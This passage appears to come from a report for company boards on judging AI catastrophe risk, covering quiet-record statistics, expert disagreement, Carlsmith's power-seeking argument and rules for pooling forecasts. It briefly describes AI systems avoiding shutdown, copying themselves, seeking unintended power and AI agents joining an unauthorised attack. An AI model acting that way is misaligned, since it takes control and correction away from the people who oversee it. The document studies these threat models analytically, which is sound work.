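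### What a quiet record allows

A harm that has never happened has a count of zero, but its probability can still be high. The earlier calculation for accident-free firms also works for years, if the yearly probability *p* is constant and the years are independent. The highest probability that four quiet years leave open at the 95% level is the one that gives them a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^4 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53

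| Years without the event | Highest yearly probability still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

The 53% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Four years without a major event would also be likely if the risk were much lower. The expert panel's forecast of a major event by 2050 implies a risk of nearly 4% a year, and at that rate four years would pass without one about 85% of the time. The absence of such an event since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is therefore very weak evidence that the forecast is exaggerated.

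Even saying that those years passed without an event above the panel's threshold requires a judgement about causes. The AI Incident Database lists a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. If the strike killed at least 50 people and would not have happened without the AI, such an event has arguably already occurred.

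A few years without a harm slightly favour lower estimates of its risk, though the rarer the harm, the weaker this evidence is. Suppose a board considers yearly risks of 1% and 10% equally likely to be right. Four years without the harm have a 96% chance if the risk is 1% and a 66% chance if it is 10%, so the board should now give the lower estimate a probability of 59% and the higher one 41%. If the two estimates were 0.1% and 1%, the same four years would raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 51%.

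### What near misses add

A forecaster can use near misses to estimate how often events reach the last safeguard, but not how often that safeguard fails. Suppose an industry has five near misses a year for four years and none becomes a disaster. By the same calculation as before, the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster could be as high as 14%, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. With five near misses a year, the yearly probability of a disaster could then be as high as 53%, the same ceiling the forecaster would get from four years without a disaster and no data on near misses.

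Near misses become more useful when there is separate evidence of how often the last safeguard fails. If tests show that it fails one time in a hundred, five near misses a year imply a disaster risk of about 5% a year. A board can ask for both numbers, and should also ask whether the tests resemble the conditions in which the safeguard has to work.

A near miss can also show that an assumption was wrong. Anyone who had put a negligible probability on hundreds of AI agents joining an unauthorised attack should have raised that probability after the Hugging Face break-in, along with any estimate of disaster that depended on it. Someone who already expected such behaviour had much less reason to revise their estimates. A rise in reported near misses is harder to interpret, since the systems may have become more dangerous or companies more open about failures.

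### When the technology changes

All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, but the AI of 2026 is very different from the AI of 2022. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can keep its name for years while the system behind it changes completely. More people and organisations also use AI now, so the same fault could do more damage.

The effect on the ceiling is large. If the yearly rate of a harm has changed steadily over four quiet years and continues to do so, these are the highest probabilities still open for the fifth year:

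| Yearly rate | Highest probability in the fifth year |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 10% |
| Stays the same | 53% |
| Doubles every year | 96% |

If the rate of a harm doubles every year, the fifth year carries more risk than the first four combined, so earlier years without harm provide hardly any reassurance. Better safeguards could make the rate fall instead, but a forecaster can't tell which is happening from the absence of harm alone. She will see a change in the rate of fraud in next year's losses, but for a harm that has never occurred, she has to judge the direction from indirect evidence, such as what new models can do, how often safeguards fail in tests, and how many people use the systems.

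## Why experts disagree

Experts with the same indirect evidence about new models and failed safeguards still give very different probabilities of catastrophe. Surveys, interviews and a long organised debate suggest that they mostly agree about what AI can do now and how bad extinction would be. They disagree about how a far more capable AI would behave and whether people could correct its mistakes in time.

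### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on AI what they believed about it and which ideas from AI safety research they knew. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences Grace and colleagues used. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, which also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

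Respondents' ratings of nine statements formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that the danger of catastrophe is exaggerated. People who saw AI as an agent that may escape control expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

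Many respondents did not clearly belong to either cluster. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone could think 5% is too high an estimate and still want people to work on a 1% risk.

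The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety research. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. An AI that runs a warehouse cannot fill orders once somebody shuts it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Field writes in the summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of this idea, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

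Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the link between knowledge and worry is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

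This weak link does not show that ignorance makes people calm, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers do so for a living. If the few safety researchers in the sample were 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the concept than everyone else, they would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if there were no link among the other respondents. Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about the engineering side of machine learning. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could say that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

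The survey's best test of cause was an experiment in which Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, among them an explanation of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people, divided among the four texts, got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, so the result is a poor guide to how months of study would affect people's views.

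### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave people far more time to change one another's minds. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were specialists who worried about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended these specialists. The other eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

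| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
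| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so the two groups' medians, 20% and 0.12%, show how far apart informed people can be, but not how common either view is. The debate moved the medians only slightly, and many participants did not attribute changes in their estimates to arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

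Participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions to be answered by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer would close, on average, about 1.2 points (about 5%) of the 22.7-point gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic.

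People already allow for the answers they consider likely, so the answer to a single question rarely changes an estimate much unless it surprises someone. The groups would also respond to different evidence, the worried participants most to results from alignment research and the sceptics most to new lethal technologies or an AI caught seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said that real demonstrations would move them. The Hugging Face break-in three years later was a demonstration of roughly that kind, so asking the same 22 people the questions again would be informative.

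Most of the remaining dispute was about the long run. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but the sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for centuries. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. When the question covered a thousand years and included huge falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the groups' median estimates were only ten percentage points apart.

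Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they were readier to trust arguments with several steps. A reader of the published summary suggested that this readiness may follow from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the record.

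### Researchers in companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at length in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reasons were that automation would make every other AI danger worse and that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it.

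Twenty out of 25 may not reflect the balance of opinion in the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations from earlier interviewees, and people who work on a subject tend to consider it important.

The interviews are more useful for showing how views differed between workplaces. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from AI that writes code to AI that does research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

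Interviewees attributed the contrast partly to experience. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism, that they remember decades of broken promises about AI, and that anyone who raises self-improvement risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate.

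The contrast in the interviews may be between the few companies that train the most capable models and everyone else, rather than between industry and academia. In the much larger LEAP panel, forecasts of AI progress hardly differed between professions. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

Events since 2025 have favoured the company researchers on speed, judging by what *Pacing the Frontier* says about automated research. Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view had also expected companies to keep models capable of such research to themselves, much as Anthropic has since done with its "Model 2". But an expert who is right about how soon AI will do research is not necessarily right about whether disaster follows.

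### Six steps to one total

Experts can divide an existential catastrophe into steps, as Murray and colleagues did with cyberattacks. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) did this for one route, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He set out six conditions for such a catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold. The last two columns below show each probability lowered and raised by ten percentage points, with the final condition capped at 100%.

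| Condition | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Building it so that it never seeks unintended power is much harder than building an attractive system that does | 40% | 30% | 50% |
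| Some systems in use seek such power, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Neither alternative would sound extreme in a conversation about a single step, but the totals differ almost eightfold, about the same ratio as between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians for extinction in the 2022 tournament. Reasonable-sounding estimates can produce larger gaps too. Someone who gives every step 33% arrives at 0.13%, and someone who gives every step 76% arrives at 19%. These totals are close to the two groups' final estimates in the adversarial collaboration.

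Changes to the least probable steps affect the total the most. Raising a 40% step by ten points increases the total by a quarter, while raising the 80% step by ten points increases it by an eighth. A director with time for only two questions should therefore ask why the probabilities of the third and fifth steps are not much higher or lower. Carlsmith called his own 5% estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

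Splitting a risk into many steps can make it look smaller than it is. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so every added step lowers the total. If the right probability for each of ten steps is 99% and a cautious person gives each 90%, she gets a total of 35% instead of 90%. She may also estimate later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, people's defences have proved weaker than they now seem, and her probability for the next step should reflect that. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called such errors the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Catastrophe could also happen in ways the steps don't cover, so Carlsmith regards the total from his six steps as a lower bound, even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI.

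A short chain can instead make an estimate too high, because it leaves out conditions that a disaster needs. The argument "AI will become smarter than people, and then we will lose control" omits everything people might do in between. Readers have to consider those responses at Carlsmith's fifth step. After a serious failure, companies could recall products and governments could ban some systems or sign treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

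One way to check an estimate is to break the same risk into many steps, then into few, and look for the cause if the results differ. Carlsmith added a shorter version of his argument for this purpose, and another framed around how likely things are to go well. He also had two doubts that restructuring the argument could not remove. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

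### An outsider's attempt to judge

Few people outside the field have described how they weigh these arguments as frankly as the mathematician Timothy Gowers does in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had always worried more about climate change. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and then invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he should be, and started reading.

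He sorts the arguments into layers. The first contains people's immediate objections, the second the common replies, the third the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that until recently he had little beyond the first layer. In January 2025 his main argument was that AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone.

The usual reply is that a system needs only an objective and the ability to plan to have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith points out that such a system need not hate anybody. Sceptics answer that engineers, unlike evolution, can choose what they build and what it pursues. The real dispute is over how much control this gives them. Carlsmith agrees that the difference from evolution is important, but thinks it is an open question whether engineers will have enough control, especially when caution puts a company at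 a disadvantage against its rivals.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject partly because, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to do something about it. Discussions of bias usually concern insiders, who may profit from alarm or from calm, but this bias can affect anyone, including a director who doesn't want to add another item to the agenda. Gowers is too uncertain to urge his own view on others.

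Other mathematicians have drawn opposite conclusions from the same events. Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible and argues that proving theorems is different from inventing the concepts behind them. He compares building self-improving AI to trying to make a living cell from simple chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can make many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

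The comparison is a fair warning that progress on parts does not guarantee a working whole. But it is weak evidence about timing, because AI has advanced far faster than the synthesis of life. The disagreement about mathematics can at least be tested, since important new theories from AI would be strong evidence against Klainerman's view.

### Four kinds of disagreement

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and find where optimists and pessimists first disagreed. On existential risk, 40% of these points of disagreement concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% facts about the past or present and 11% values, leaving about 4% for definitions. These shares are rough, because guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts and speakers often leave their values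 unstated. The adversarial collaboration, which used a different method, also found more disagreement about the future than about morality.

The podcast study compares LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates lie at opposite ends of the published range. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

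Someone who has to act on experts' advice need only separate four kinds of disagreement, because each calls for a different response. Disagreements about definitions are the easiest to remove, by asking both experts for the probability of one precisely specified event. In the adversarial collaboration, two groups whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 differed more than a hundredfold gave 40% and 30% when the question covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. A listener who had asked only about "serious harm from AI" might never have noticed the larger disagreement about catastrophe.

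Some disagreements are about facts that will become clear within a few years, such as whether AI can run a research project without help. The listener should ask both experts now what they expect and by when, and how much each possible result would change their estimate of the harm. She should keep a record of the answers, because people easily forget what they used to expect. If no result would change either expert's estimate, there is no point in waiting for one.

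Experts disagree most about facts that nobody will observe in time, such as whether people could regain control of an AI far more capable than themselves. A board cannot settle these questions, but it can find out exactly where two experts disagree by asking both to put probabilities on the same chain of steps. It can also ask each to state the other's best argument and answer it, which soon reveals anyone who knows only the basic arguments. If both do this well and still disagree, more meetings are unlikely to bring them together, and the board should plan on the assumption that either could be right.

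Two experts can agree on every probability and still disagree about values, on which an AI researcher has no more authority than a director. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not. A listener can check whether two experts who disagree differ on values by asking what each would recommend if they knew the probability was 1%. If their advice still differs, they disagree about how much to give up for safety, how much future generations matter, or whether a world run by well-meaning machines would be a catastrophe.

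## Combining estimates that differ

Boards usually want one number for the risk register, even when experts disagree. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. When a harm is rare, the common pooling rules can give answers that differ several-fold, and which rule is defensible depends on why the experts disagree.

### Five advisers

Suppose a company asks five advisers to estimate the chance that an AI agent's error will cost it $400 million within a year. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

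The median is 1%, and the arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 3 + 10) / 5 = 2.9%. A trimmed mean leaves out some of the highest and lowest answers before averaging. Leaving out one answer at each end gives (0.5 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.5%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The five answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 32.3 and 1 to 9. Multiplying the second numbers gives about 5.7 billion. Because there are five advisers, we take the fifth root, which is 89.5. Odds of 1 to 89.5 are a probability of 1 in 90.5, or 1.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, gives the same result and is easier in a spreadsheet.

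Changing one answer at a time shows which advisers drive each result:

| Change | Median | Mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Highest adviser says 20%, not 10% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Lowest adviser says 0.001%, not 0.1% | 1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Middle adviser says 2%, not 1% | 2% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The adviser who said 10% accounts for more than two-thirds of the mean. The median depends only on the middle adviser's answer, as long as the other answers stay on the same side of it. All five answers affect the geometric mean, but an extremely low one can pull it down sharply, and one answer of 0% makes it zero whatever the other four are.

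The rules differ much less when the probabilities are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose three models put the chance of a hurricane reaching Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the geometric mean of odds gives 31%, and the mean is 35%. The highest of these is 1.4 times the lowest, compared with almost three times for the five advisers.

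### When each rule is defensible

The mean is exactly right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%. The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress also describe alternative cases, so a weighted mean is the right way to combine them.

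The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* extends this argument to experts. Suppose one adviser has taken everything relevant into account, the others add nothing, and the board has no idea which adviser is the good one. The board should then give each answer an equal chance of being right and average them, which gives 2.9%. But if it thought the adviser who said 10% had only a 5% chance of being the good one, and divided the rest equally among the other four, the result would be 1.6%. The board could replace such guesses with weights from seed questions.

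The case for the mean is weaker when every adviser has some useful evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List think that procedural fairness, but not accuracy, can justify the mean. A committee might still choose the mean to give every member an equal say.

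The median is a good choice when some answers may be careless or exaggerated and nobody can tell which. One reader of the essay on averaging imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make the tickets look like a bargain, but the median is a sensible one in 100 million.

Another reader replied with a case where the same numbers call for the opposite response. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine see a long sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Taking the median here discards the only estimate from someone who checked. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no formula can separate them, and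 somebody has to ask the tenth person for her reasons.

The geometric mean of odds suits advisers who have all seen the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that it gives exactly the right answer when two estimates repeat the same evidence, and when two forecasters with separate evidence both exaggerate by doubling their log-odds. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) finds that, under certain assumptions, the geometric mean gives the same answer as a person who started from the experts' shared view and updated correctly after hearing their opinions. Under standard assumptions, the arithmetic mean cannot do this except in trivial cases.

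Pooling estimates by the geometric mean of their odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The pooled probability of each event is about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A board that pools estimates for several kinds of loss should check the total.

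### When advisers hold different information

If experts have different evidence, the pooled estimate should sometimes lie outside the range of their answers. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, each finds separate evidence for the event, and each moves to 80%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would be at 94%. Tammet and colleagues get this figure by multiplying the two forecasters' odds of 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1. Any average of the two answers would be 80%.

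Forecasters often "extremise" a pooled figure, usually by pushing it away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the right answer is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so errors pull the mean towards the middle. Second, sensible people keep their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, but the group is missing less than any one member. The first reason applies to the mean but not the median, while the second applies to both.

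Their formula turns a pooled probability *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, the value they use as an illustration, 70% becomes 89%. If forecasters are overconfident, *a* should be below 1, which pulls the figure towards 50%, and Baron and colleagues found such cases too.

For rare harms, 50% is usually the wrong point to move a combined estimate away from. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes the correct adjustment as a move away from the prior, the probability people would have given before seeing their own evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and the combined estimate should be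 50%.

The same mistake would produce an enormous error for the five advisers. Pushing their geometric mean of 1.1% away from 50% with *a* = 2.5 gives about 0.0013%, far below the lowest adviser's answer. But if all five had started from an industry record of 0.1%, the same push away from 0.1% would give 29%. A board should refuse any extremised figure unless its author can state the starting point and explain why the advisers' evidence is separate. Advisers usually share part of their evidence, and Tammet and colleagues find that when they do, in general no single value of *a* fully corrects the result.

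### What comparisons on past questions found

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) compared pooling rules on four years of forecasts about world events. For untrained people forecasting a month ahead, taking the mean cancelled random errors, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but it also pulled forecasts towards 50% and diluted useful information, which lost about 0.02 of that gain. The trimmed mean removed most of the pull towards 50%. A close relative of the geometric mean of odds removed almost all of the pull, so Satopää and colleagues recommend that rule over the mean, the trimmed mean and the median. For superforecasters, trimming made almost no difference.

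In an earlier study of more than 1,300 experts, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a rule that averages the log-odds of the forecasts and then extremises the result, moving it further from 50%. Extremising improved the scores. Forecasters who discussed the essay on averaging reported that the median and the geometric mean of odds had both scored better than the mean on past Metaculus questions.

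Other comparisons found little difference in performance between the rules. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, pooled the forecasts of three leading models in four ways. The Brier scores ranged from 0.194 to 0.197, each with a margin of error of about 0.024. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more complex methods.

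A method's advantage can also disappear when it is retested. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a practical guide, once suggested a correction that had worked on Metaculus data. When its author later repeated the test, the correction no longer beat the geometric mean of odds.

None of this shows which rule is best for catastrophes. The questions in the 2022 comparison stayed open for at most six months, and Satopää and colleagues replaced every forecast of 0% with 1% to make the calculations possible. That is reasonable for questions about elections and treaties, but with the five advisers it would turn an estimate of 0% into a higher probability than two of them gave. For rare harms, a board has to rely mostly on the theory and on what it knows about its advisers.

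### How much a crowd knows

Every averaging rule works by letting one person's errors cancel another's, and errors that everyone shares do not cancel. Suppose each expert's error has variance *v*, a measure of its typical size, and any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For independent experts it would be *v*/*n*. The number of independent experts who would do as well is therefore

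*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Experts asked | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors in experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a thousand experts provide about as much information as three independent ones. At a correlation of *r*, a board can never get the equivalent of more than 1/*r* independent experts, however many people it asks. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low".

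Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of extinction, because that requires knowing the right answers, but it is unlikely to be zero. AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, and in the 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on all four benchmark questions. A survey of 1,321 researchers is a good measure of what researchers think, but it may provide only as much information about the danger itself as a few independent experts would.

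For language models, researchers can measure the correlation between errors on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main test, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

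Correlations are higher when models estimate quantities, which is closer to what a board would ask for. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports average correlations between about 0.6 and 0.8 among 15 small models, depending on the measure. By the formula, 15 such models count as fewer than two independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either, because its answers scatter around the same wrong value.

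Larger models may be no more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

### What 241 language models answered

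In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question about extinction or similar disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

| | Language models | AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

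It would be a serious misreading to treat the models' 241 answers as independent, which would give their mean a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including published polls of experts, and also reflect the developers' training choices. In 18% of the answers, the model's explanation referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and more answers may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

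Some results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model at the low end of the price range estimated 7%, and one at the high end estimated 13%. More capable models may have a better grasp of what AI can do, or they may have been trained differently, and Kauk's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, which could also be due to shared training data.

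If a director asks five chatbots and each answers "about 10%", all five answers may come from the same set of published opinions. Human advisers who consult a chatbot before answering will draw on those opinions too, and their agreement will look like separate confirmation. A board can reduce this problem by asking each adviser where the number came from and counting answers with the same source only once.

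### When to report more than one figure

A single figure misleads when answers fall into two separate groups. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, and neither describes what either group believes. The median of all the participants would be just as arbitrary, because with eleven people in each group and no overlap, adding one person to either group would move the median into that group's range. A board paper should give both groups' medians, with the size of each group and the main reason for its view.

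Boards should not combine estimates that answer different questions. Averaging Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% for human extinction with Amodei's 25% for things going badly gives 17.5%, which is not the probability of any event. If the advisers can't all answer the same question, the board should list their estimates in separate rows of a table, each with its event, date and conditions.

The third case is when the choice of rule changes the decision. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two estimates, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and multiplied odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so the choice between them cannot affect a decision that depends on whether an event is more likely than not. But precautions against a very costly harm can be worthwhile when its probability is 2% or less, and in that range the rules often give different results. In one of the simulations, a check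 cost a fifth of the loss it would prevent, and using the wrong rule raised the avoidable cost by about 10%.

If a precaution is justified only when the risk exceeds 2%, the five advisers' combined estimate supports it under the mean but not under the other three rules, so whoever chose the rule would have made the decision for the board. All four rules would agree if the threshold were 0.8% or 5%. The person preparing the paper should therefore calculate all four before reporting one, to see whether they agree.

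When the rules disagree, the board should see all five answers. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) surveys methods that include keeping a range of probabilities instead of reducing it to one number. Here the range is 0.1% to 10%. It summarizes the estimates fairly, but it doesn't settle whether to buy the precaution, because the 2% threshold lies inside it. Most of the difference between the rules comes from the adviser who said 10%, so the board should find out what evidence she has that the others lack.

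## Choosing what to do when estimates differ

A board can often make a sound decision while its advisers still disagree about the probability of harm. It only has to know whether the probability is high enough to justify a precaution, and advisers who disagree about the exact figure may agree about that.

### The break-even probability

That level is the break-even probability of the precaution:

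break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

The cost and the probability must cover the same period. Suppose the company with five advisers can pay $2 million a year for a safeguard that removes 80% of the risk of losing $400 million to an AI agent's error. The break-even probability is 2 / (0.8 × 400), or 0.63% a year. The advisers' combined estimate was 1% by the median, 1.1% by the geometric mean of odds, 1.5% by the trimmed mean and 2.9% by the mean. All four are above 0.63%, so the board can buy the safeguard without deciding which pooling rule is right.

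At $5 million a year, the break-even probability is 1.56%. The mean is above that, which favours buying, but the median, the geometric mean of odds and the trimmed mean are below it, the trimmed mean only slightly.

Before arguing about the probability, the board should check the other numbers, which are often easier to settle. If the $5 million safeguard removes only 40% of the risk, the break-even probability doubles to 3.1%, and buying is no longer justified even using the mean. If the error would also cost customers and the public $600 million, and the board counts those losses too, the break-even probability falls to 0.63% and buying is justified under all four rules.

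The formula treats a $400 million loss as 400 times as bad as a $1 million loss. For a company worth $500 million, it is worse than that, because the company would lose most of what it has. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which treats losing half of one's money as equally bad at any level of wealth. For this company, using logarithmic utility lowers the break-even probability of the $5 million safeguard from 1.56% to 0.79%, so the median estimate of 1% justifies buying it.

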